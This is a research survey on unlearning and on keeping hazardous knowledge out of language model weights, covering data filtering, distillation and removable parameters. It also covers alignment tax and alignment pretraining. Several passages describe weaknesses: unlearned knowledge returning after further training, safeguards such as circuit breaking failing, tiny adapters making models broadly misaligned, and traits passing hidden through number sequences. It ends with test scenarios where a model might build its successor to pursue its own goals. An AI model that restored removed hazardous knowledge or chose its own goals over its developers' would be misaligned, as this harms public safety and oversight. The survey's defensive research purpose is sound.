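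Krishnan and colleagues asked whether it matters how often a model has seen a fact. They generated 10,000 invented biographies and 60,000 questions about them, following the design of Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained four GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies and on the questions about half of the people. They also divided the people into four groups and showed the models the biographies of one group, a sixth of the total, ten times as often as the others. The models learned to complete about 99 percent of the biographies and correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions about the people whose questions they had not seen.

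Krishnan and colleagues used only questions for unlearning, so they could test whether a fact also disappeared from biographies. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced the score on questions about employers to below 20 percent for both frequent and infrequent people, so the two groups looked equally forgotten. But when the model had to complete a biography, it scored about 20 points higher on frequent people. After refusal training, the score for completing biographies stayed at or above 98 percent for both groups.

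Frequency had the same effect with the preference method, and the effect persisted at every model size. Larger models also lost more of their ability to answer the targeted questions but kept more of their ability to complete the biographies.

All four models had plenty of spare capacity, so the larger models' extra room probably doesn't explain this. The biographies contain roughly 600,000 bits, counting names, and even the smallest model could hold about 40 million at 2 bits per parameter. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when capacity runs out. A likelier explanation is that larger models can change how they answer questions with less effect on how they complete biographies.

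Krishnan and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, so they could count how often a subject and an answer occurred close together. They used capitals of countries, authors of books and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts. In each set, the typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical infrequent one. The model forgot infrequent facts faster and more completely. For frequent facts, it sometimes stopped giving the right answer but still classified that answer as true, and its score on this test stayed above 99 percent of the original.

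The facts a model learns most easily are also the hardest to remove. A hazardous fact that appears in only a few documents may be easier to suppress than one in every textbook. But Krishnan and colleagues asked about the facts in different ways without retraining the models to see whether the facts came back, so they haven't shown that the infrequent facts were erased.

### Memorized details and shared patterns

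A theory of training suggests why some content is hard to unlearn. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, start from a model that already fits its data, with its weights at a low point of the loss. Each step of unlearning lowers the loss on the data to retain and raises it on the data to forget. The model forgets if the weights move away from that point, but unlearning fails if they return to it.

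A simplified case with a single direction shows the idea. Let w be the distance from the low point, and let h_r and h_f be the curvature of the loss on the retained and forgotten data. With learning rate η and weight α on forgetting, each step multiplies w by

1 − η[(1 − α)h_r − αh_f].

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the factor is 0.96 if both sets of data depend equally on this direction (h_r = h_f = 1). After 100 steps, w has shrunk to 2 percent of its starting value, and the model is almost back where it began. If only the forgotten data depend on this direction (h_r = 0), the factor is 1.03, and w grows to 19 times its starting value in 100 steps.

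Chang and Khanna's full analysis covers many directions and the randomness of training on small batches. They call the alignment between examples coherence, and derive thresholds that determine whether the weights stay or escape. For a two-layer network, they show that coherence is lower when the network has memorized noise specific to each example than when it has learned a signal the examples share. Memorized details should therefore be easier to unlearn.

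They confirmed this in small networks and in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They added different amounts of random noise to the images, which the classifier had to memorize. After 450 steps of unlearning, the average loss on the forgotten images was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most, although individual runs varied widely.

The theory fits the finding of Merullo and colleagues that memorized passages depend on directions that few other texts use. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues the opposite, that unusual examples are harder to remove because a model learns them late and after many updates. Krishnan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which passages a language model could recite were harder to unlearn. Frequency may account for part of this conflict. Models often recite passages they have seen many times, and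 these may be harder to remove than a detail seen once, even though both count as memorized. Chang and Khanna measured how quickly the loss rose, which doesn't show whether a detail was erased or hidden.

### Losing access with room to spare

Models can also lose access to facts when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one after another, to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model could answer only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on the twentieth. When they used varied examples, it could answer 46 percent.

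They then measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact. Suppose that learning a fact raises the log-probability of the statement from −40 to −10. If it later falls to −19, the model has kept about 70 percent of the gain. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, it had kept a median of 69 percent of the gain. Of its wrong answers, 68.8 percent contained something from a fact it had learned later.

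Twenty facts take up almost none of such a model's capacity, so later facts did not have to displace earlier ones. But O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered. Part of the gain may have come from the format all the statements shared rather than from the facts. Repeated training also damaged the model's general abilities, which could explain some of the failures.

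*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a fact can become inaccessible and return. As a pretrained model learned facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed while it could still recall almost none of the new ones, so the new facts are unlikely to have displaced the old ones. Recall of the old facts then recovered, although the training never repeated them, and later slowly declined again. When the new facts concerned real people and things, recall of the old facts never recovered. Those old facts may have become permanently inaccessible or been erased.

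### Would a full model erase more?

If a model has no spare capacity, it can store 10,000 new bits only by losing 10,000 old ones, and no recovery test could retrieve the old bits from the weights alone. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this. They trained small models on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish. To protect the models' existing knowledge, they penalized any change in predictions on text the models had generated.

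One model with 6 million parameters had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was close to its capacity. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish with little loss of English. When Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Longer training might make a model harder to change for other reasons, but this comparison makes limited capacity the more likely cause.

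The protective penalty mattered more than size, however, and it eliminated most forgetting in models with spare capacity. This fits the other evidence that a model can lose abilities even when it has room for them, because nothing in the training objective preserves them.

These experiments don't involve unlearning. During unlearning, a capacity limit forces a full model to erase knowledge only if the training adds enough new information. Suppose a full model must stop answering questions about 1,000 facts of 10 bits each. A general rule to decline such questions takes far fewer than 10,000 bits, so the model can keep nearly all of the facts. Teaching it 1,000 random false answers instead would take up to 10,000 new bits. The model would then have to erase something, but the limit alone doesn't determine what, so it might erase other knowledge and keep the original facts.

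Studies of how model size affects unlearning mostly measure outputs. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) trained image classifiers of many widths and tuned five unlearning methods separately for each width. Unlearning usually worked better in classifiers wide enough to fit all their training images, because it could change their outputs near the forgotten images without changing other outputs. Narrow classifiers had often failed to memorize the images, so there was less to unlearn.

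Alon and Dar judged success by the classifiers' answers and losses, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that spare capacity makes unlearning harder. A precise local change can also be a good way to hide information without erasing it. In the work of Krishnan and colleagues, larger models suppressed the targeted answers more cleanly but retained more of the underlying knowledge.

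*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that language models of different sizes had similar forgetting scores, but larger models kept more of their other abilities. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) likewise found that, among models that process both images and text, one with 13 billion parameters lost less general ability than one with 7 billion, which it attributes to redundant parameters. Neither result shows how much of the unlearned information a recovery test would bring back.

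Reducing a model's capacity before unlearning may help. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), pruning a model first brought the result closer to that of retraining. This would be expected if spare weights allow information to stay hidden. But experiments by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro showed that pruning alone can destroy memorized content, so the pruned model may simply have had less to unlearn.

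Other explanations account for more of the evidence than spare capacity does. Rounding reverses unlearning because the updates are small, and larger updates prevented this in models of the same size. A fact can survive in one form after unlearning removes it in another because the model stores it in several places. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that models store related facts about a person or thing in different forms, so separate edits often remove only part of them. A model may also reconstruct a fact by reasoning from related ones. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), forgetting went deeper when unlearning removed those related facts too. The birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments are the clearest evidence against capacity as the main cause, because the same methods removed them much more thoroughly than pretrained facts, even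 though the model had just as much room.

Hiding could still depend on spare capacity. To test this, researchers could fill a small model with random facts and teach the same facts to a larger model, which would have room left over. They would then replace some of the facts in both models with new random ones and run a recovery test on the old facts. If the old facts were recoverable only from the larger model, capacity would be the reason.

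## What keeps information out of the weights?

Unlearning starts with weights that already hold the information, and its usual objectives do little to reward removing it. Developers can instead filter the training text so that the model never learns the information. They can also train a new model on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning, or design training so that the information collects in a part of the model they can later delete.

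### Filtering the training text

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biological threats. To find these documents, they had a language model list technical terms from research papers on the subject. About 92 percent of documents contained at most one of the terms and went straight into the training set. A strong filter discarded all the rest, while a weak filter discarded only those that a small classifier flagged. Even with the classifier, screening added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

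Both tests of hazardous knowledge used biology questions from WMDP. In one, the completion test, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores about 25 percent on either test.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
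| Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the completion score to chance and left general ability about the same. The multiple-choice score stayed ten points above chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The models may have ruled out wrong answers using remaining clues in the options or general knowledge of biology.

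To test how long this ignorance would last, the researchers trained the models further on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, quickly failed when training continued on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Unrelated text can restore knowledge only if a model already has it, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models had never stored it.

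The protection is modest in absolute terms, since the 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect suitable text, and they note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When a prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods worked well together. However, no combination withstood further training followed by a prompt containing the answer.

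Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

### Missed passages

Filtering training data involves a tradeoff between missing relevant text and discarding harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that one setting of the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of relevant documents, but that only 44 percent of what it removed was relevant. A few missed documents may not matter if the facts in them appear less often than the model's threshold frequency. But that threshold falls as models grow, so the same filter may not be good enough for a larger model.

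Removing single words or phrases from the training data discards less useful text than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

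Rathi and Radford also tested the objection that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that a model only needs to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones to learn this. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

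Developers can also use the discarded text to make a subject harder to learn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models on text without medical documents, but after every 50 steps it took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Each model was then trained on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. A model with about 1 billion parameters took 2.09 million tokens to reach that level, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. A model with 113 million parameters took only three times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

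The figure for filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens, is roughly the length of 16 research papers, far too little to teach a model medicine. Most of the improvement probably came from learning the style of medical papers, which are rare in the educational web pages used for pretraining. The figure therefore probably doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens did not undo the filter. Answering questions is a better test of knowledge. On medical questions, the suppressed model scored lower than the document-filtered one throughout the further training but ended level with one trained on token-filtered text.

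Gradient ascent also exposes the model to the documents that the filter removed, so the model's weights depend on their content. The method may hide information or obstruct learning, whereas a perfect filter would leave none of that information in the weights.

### Teaching a fresh model

Filtering training data can't change a model that is already trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get a similar result from such a model. They first trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

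All three models now behaved alike. But with further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened when the skills to forget were multiplication and division. Matching the outputs of a model that never saw the data is therefore not enough to erase the knowledge from the weights.

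A fresh student can learn about the teacher only through the teacher's outputs. Let Y be the answer to a factual question, and suppose that neither the student's random starting weights nor the texts used as prompts contain information about it. Then

I(student's weights; Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs; Y).

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher's outputs can't learn information that those outputs don't carry, even if the teacher's weights contain it. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has that information, and imitation training creates no pressure to remove it.

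The teacher's outputs have to be uninformative. A teacher that assigns the correct year an unusually low probability gives its student a clue to the answer. One of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested avoids this by training the teacher to give every token the same probability on the material to forget. Students of teachers that had undergone unlearning relearned that material much more slowly than the teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

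Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. It was less convincing on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. There it made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 percentage points, and other methods offered a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text.

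### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when they seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when the student and teacher had the same starting weights.

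A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ, which produces the preference. Let J describe how the outputs on some unrelated text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The component of this movement along the teacher's change is proportional to

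δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away in that direction. If the student starts from different weights, the same change δ need not have the same effect, and the argument no longer applies.

Later results show that shared starting weights help but aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) taught small Pythia models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on numbers that these models wrote. They counted a transfer when the student gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

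| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only those frequencies, students of Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference. Removing every mention of a trait from the teacher's outputs can therefore leave information about it behind.

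This matters for unlearning because developers often start a student from weights derived from the teacher, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes. Lee and colleagues' lower-compute method also does this, since it keeps part of the unlearned model. However, a preference for one animal takes very few bits, so these experiments don't show that thousands of unlearned facts could pass to a student in the same way.

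### Collecting knowledge in removable parameters

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject but controls which parameters store it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) did this in a model with 0.7 billion parameters by directing what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small part of its feed-forward layers. With that part removed, and even after retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

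Shilov and colleagues refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

- Articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- A tenth of the other articles trained the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that it learned to work without them.
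- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

This method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters specialize in a subject, even unlabeled text on that subject changes them more than other text does. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

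The Wikipedia model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology before it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed the same amount. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed only 13 million tokens. The Wikipedia model took about 5 to 6 percent more computing power to train to the same general performance.

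The reserved parameters also have limited capacity. They make up about 2 percent of the weights in each layer, or at most about 5 million parameters, which could store roughly 10 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Labeled biology articles can change only these parameters, so a developer who also wants a version that knows biology well may need to reserve more. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds separate modules for different subjects, so that one model can give different users access to different knowledge.

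### Keeping records outside the weights

A model that looks up facts in a database can lose a fact when someone deletes the record. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trained language models to work this way. Deleting the records of invented authors made a model forget them without harming its other abilities. Developers have to prepare for this by marking the facts in the training text and pretraining the model to look them up. In a later version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), factual precision fell substantially when the model could not use its database, which suggests that most of the facts were stored outside the weights.

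*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested deletion with database lookup switched on and off. With lookup off, the models almost never gave the deleted answer. With it on, they still gave the answer for 0.7 percent of deleted facts in the standard database and 13.6 percent in a database designed to make deletion difficult. Since the models almost never produced deleted answers from their weights alone, these answers must have come from records that remained in the database.

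*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image classifiers. For each training image, the system stores a key for finding similar images and a vector that training adjusts to hold details of that image. To classify a new image, it finds the most similar keys and combines the predictions their vectors support. Deleting an image means deleting its key and vector. During training, the system sometimes hides the vector or the image so that the classifier doesn't rely entirely on either.

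Some of an image's details may end up in the shared weights rather than the vector, because the shared weights train on the image too. Laguna and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could tell that a deleted image had been in the training data. Their system resisted this attack better than methods that unlearn after training.

### When deletion requires more memory

These systems store more than an ordinary classifier or language model needs, so that they can later delete part of what they stored. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that some extra storage can be unavoidable. The theorem applies when the unlearning procedure has only the trained model and the examples to delete, and must match, exactly or approximately, the result of retraining on the remaining examples.

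A learner that looks for the point on a line where examples change from negative to positive might store only the position of the leftmost positive example. It stores 3 whether the positive examples are at 3, 7 and 12 or at 3, 9 and 12. If someone then asks to delete the example at 3, retraining would give 7 in the first case and 9 in the second. But the unlearning procedure receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't give the right result in both unless the model stored something about the next example.

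To count the missing bits, take a line with N = 8,192 positions, divided into n = 8 stretches of 1,024. Each stretch contains one positive example at a random position. The ordinary learner stores the first example, which takes

log₂ (N ÷ n) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

Suppose people may ask to delete up to m = 4 examples. If they delete the first, the answer becomes the second. If they delete the first two, it becomes the third, and so on up to the fifth. The request reveals the deleted positions but not the next one, so the model must have stored the second to fifth examples in advance:

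m × log₂ (N ÷ n) = 4 × 10 = 40 bits.

If the procedure may give the wrong position a tenth of the time, the bound of Radić and colleagues falls only slightly, to about 34 bits.

The extra information concerns the examples that remain, so storing it does not conflict with forgetting the deleted ones, but a full model would have to give up something else to make room. A developer who keeps the remaining data can avoid storing this information in the model. Most unlearning methods for language models use some of that data, so the theorem doesn't directly limit them. It does apply to gradient ascent that uses only the deleted examples. Radić and colleagues have not calculated how much extra information a language model would need.

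### The methods side by side

The tests in this table differ too much to rank the methods by resistance.

| Method | Study | What it removes or keeps out | Main cost | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on a subject | Under 1% more computing; some harmless text lost | 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology, 6.9 billion parameters |
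| Token filtering | Rathi and Radford | Words and phrases on a subject | A token classifier; slightly weaker biology | Medical questions and further training, 1.8 billion parameters |
| Filtering with suppression | Glarou and Jaggi | Documents, plus some of the ability to learn the subject | Extra training steps; weaker biology | Further training on medical papers, 1 billion parameters |
| Distillation after unlearning | Lee and colleagues | Knowledge that the teacher's outputs don't reveal | 60–80% of the cost of retraining for the cheaper version | Relearning Korean or arithmetic in small models; hazardous knowledge with 2 billion parameters |
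| Removable parameters | Shilov and colleagues | Knowledge collected in reserved weights | 5–6% more computing | Further training on biology articles, 254 million parameters |
| External database | Raeesi and Roed | Deleted records | Marking facts and special pretraining | Questions about deleted facts, with lookup on and off |
| Key deletion | Laguna and colleagues | Stored details of single images | A key and vector for every training image | Attempts to detect whether a deleted image was in the training data |

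## Do values compete with knowledge for capacity?

Developers filter training text to keep information out of a model's weights, but they use alignment training to add values, which have to be stored in the same parameters as the model's facts. If those parameters have limited capacity, teaching a model good values might displace some of its knowledge, or a model packed with knowledge might have little room for values. Whether that happens depends on which resource values and knowledge would compete for.

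### Three kinds of competition

Values could compete with knowledge in the literal sense that both take up limited storage. If so, a full model could acquire a disposition only by losing an equal amount of information about something else. It should lose mainly rare facts, because they help least in predicting the training data, and larger models trained on the same data should lose less. If a model already used its capacity as well as possible, no change to the training procedure could prevent the loss.

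Values and knowledge could also compete for shared internal representations. Because many concepts share the same directions and weights, training a model to be more cautious can make it worse at arithmetic even when it has spare capacity. If training the same behaviour into the same model in another way avoids the damage, that suggests the cause was interference rather than a lack of capacity.

Values and knowledge would compete for space in the training data even if a model had unlimited parameters, because a training run processes a limited number of tokens and each document about good conduct replaces a document about something else. If a model loses knowledge for this reason, it should lose about as much when any other text of the same length replaces those documents, and restoring them should reverse the loss.

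A lower benchmark score after alignment training fits all of these explanations, so it can't show on its own that a model ran out of capacity.

### How many bits a disposition takes

A disposition needs no more extra storage than the smallest weight change that produces it. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) looked for such a change in three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by training adapters on harmful requests paired with refusals. An adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, stores one number for each of a weight matrix's d rows and k columns, and adds to each entry the product of its row's number and its column's number. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as retraining all the weights did.

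In the largest model, it was usually enough to adapt one matrix in each of 16 middle layers. Each of these matrices connects 5,120 numbers with 13,824, so the update has

16 × (5,120 + 13,824) = 303,104 parameters,

or about 0.002 percent of the model.

A more generous round figure is an update of 1 million parameters to a model with 7 billion. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) cites earlier findings that adapters of about this size can be effective, and introduces a type that can shrink to a single trained parameter. If the update and the model hold equally many bits per parameter, the update accounts for

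1 million ÷ 7 billion = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percent of capacity.

At 2 bits per parameter, the update can hold 2 million of the model's 14 billion bits, enough to store the facts about roughly 36,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Even if every parameter of the update used all 16 of its bits, the update's capacity would be only 0.11 percent of those 14 billion bits.

Bad dispositions can also take little capacity. In earlier work, a single rank-1 adapter made Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same setup but questions how robust the effect is.

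In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program, in bits, that brings a pretrained model to a given score on a task. The program may contain a prompt, an adapter or a compressed set of fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can change every weight and still add little information, because a short program can be enough to reproduce the new weights from the original ones.

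A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to 72 percent on school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models tested scored above 30 percent. Following instructions is closer to a disposition, and the best scores on it took roughly 10 to 25 million bits, at most 0.18 percent of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model.

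These lengths are upper bounds, and some may be very loose. For the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, the best mathematics score came from a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model. The tasks are also simpler than values. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested refusals of plain harmful requests, without attempts to trick the model, and a disposition that persists in unfamiliar situations may need more bits. But such a disposition would need 140 million bits to fill even 1 percent of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, 70 times as many as the million-parameter update can hold.

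### What pretraining has already stored

A small update may do no more than select among concepts the model learned in pretraining, which took much more capacity to store. To make a model refuse harmful requests, an adapter only has to connect the model's existing concept of harm with refusal, so it doesn't need to contain a description of harm. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly brings them out.

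Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the objection precise. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that does a task T well from scratch, and C(T | θ) the length when the program can use a model with weights θ. The information the model already contains about the task is then

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

Studies of small updates measure only C(T | θ). Nobody has a good way to estimate C(T), but it is probably large. After adaptation, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 with random weights scored at most 27 percent on following instructions, compared with 69 percent for the pretrained version.

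Other results suggest that small updates reuse what the model already contains. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* builds on a type of adapter that only recombines the main directions already present in a weight matrix. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that tracked which tasks its usual assistant persona preferred. Pushing the activations along this direction moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six personas. But in open-ended conversation, the same direction could make an evil persona more evil. The direction seems to represent how strongly the current persona favours something, so what each persona favours must come from elsewhere in the model or from the prompt.

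Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws and found a direction associated with misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This direction was already detectable in the model before any alignment training. The adapters' weight changes lined up with it up to 3.7 times as much as expected by chance.

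The objection is right about how much capacity values use in total, but this affects competition less than one might expect. A model needs a concept of harm to predict news reports, novels and court judgments, so it would learn the concept during pretraining even if nobody cared about its values. The extra capacity that values use is then close to the size of the update. This reasoning fails for concepts that a model needs to act well but that rarely help it predict text.

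### Why alignment training costs ability

If dispositions take so few bits, the alignment tax needs another explanation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

alignment tax = score on general abilities before safety training − score after.

They attribute part of it to interference. Each step of safety training moves the weights in the direction that most improves safety, and some of that movement may undo earlier learning. Their method uses a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers to estimate which directions matter for general abilities, then removes the part of each safety step that lies along those directions. Suppose a safety step would move two weights by 3 and 4, and only the first weight affects truthfulness. The method would move them by 0 and 4 instead. For small steps, this leaves the loss on the truthful examples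 unchanged.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B first on examples of safe responses and then on pairs of better and worse responses. Higher scores are better in every row:

| Test | Original | Ordinary safety training | Safety training with protected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe handling of harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short questions about facts (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
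| Exam questions (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The protected model has the same number of parameters as the others, yet it learned the safety behaviour and kept nearly all of its original ability to follow instructions. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain the loss of ability that protection prevented. Protection also helped in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, where a lack of capacity would be more likely.

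The choice of protected directions also mattered. In another experiment that used only pairs of responses, the SimpleQA score was 1.6 without protection, 1.9 when Sun and colleagues protected a direction taken from helpful answers, and 3.2 when they protected one taken from truthful answers.

Interference doesn't explain everything in the table, since the protected model lost more on MMLU than the ordinarily trained one. Sun and colleagues mention other possible causes of the tax, including poorly chosen data and a model that refuses too readily. Refusals probably affect SimpleQA scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 1.9 to 0.3 with ordinary training but rose to 3.3 with protection. Protecting a model's knowledge can't add new facts, so the score must also depend on something else, such as how willing the model is to answer.

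Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments also point to interference. Retraining all the weights made their models safer but worse at reasoning, while rank-1 adapters made them about as safe and largely preserved their reasoning. Using a simple linear model, they show how full retraining can destroy an ability the new task never uses. The new training data contain a little random noise along the directions the old task depends on. The noise predicts nothing, so training gradually shrinks the weights along those directions to zero, regardless of the model's capacity.

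An adapter can change only a few directions, and it uses them first for the new task. If its rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the theory limits the loss on the old task to about

C × Δ ÷ D,

where C is the loss of a model that knows nothing about the old task, and D measures how many directions the old task is spread over. With Δ = 3, the limit is 2.5 percent of C if D is 120, but 20 percent if D is 15. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use this to explain why adapters failed to give a good balance on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability to preserve was following instructions. They suspect that this ability is spread over fewer directions than reasoning. But the model was also much smaller than the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the kind of ability from the size of the model.

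A small update can do a lot of damage, so the number of bits in an update is a poor guide to how much it disturbs a model. When Sun and colleagues used adapters for both stages of safety training on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's instruction-following score fell to 29, compared with 52 under ordinary training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes alignment as concentrated in a few directions, along which small movements cause large losses.

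### Teaching values during pretraining

Developers usually train values into a model after pretraining, but Ji and colleagues found that models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the discussion of AI in the pretraining text itself. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

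The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, a model might have to choose whether to build its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The rest tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

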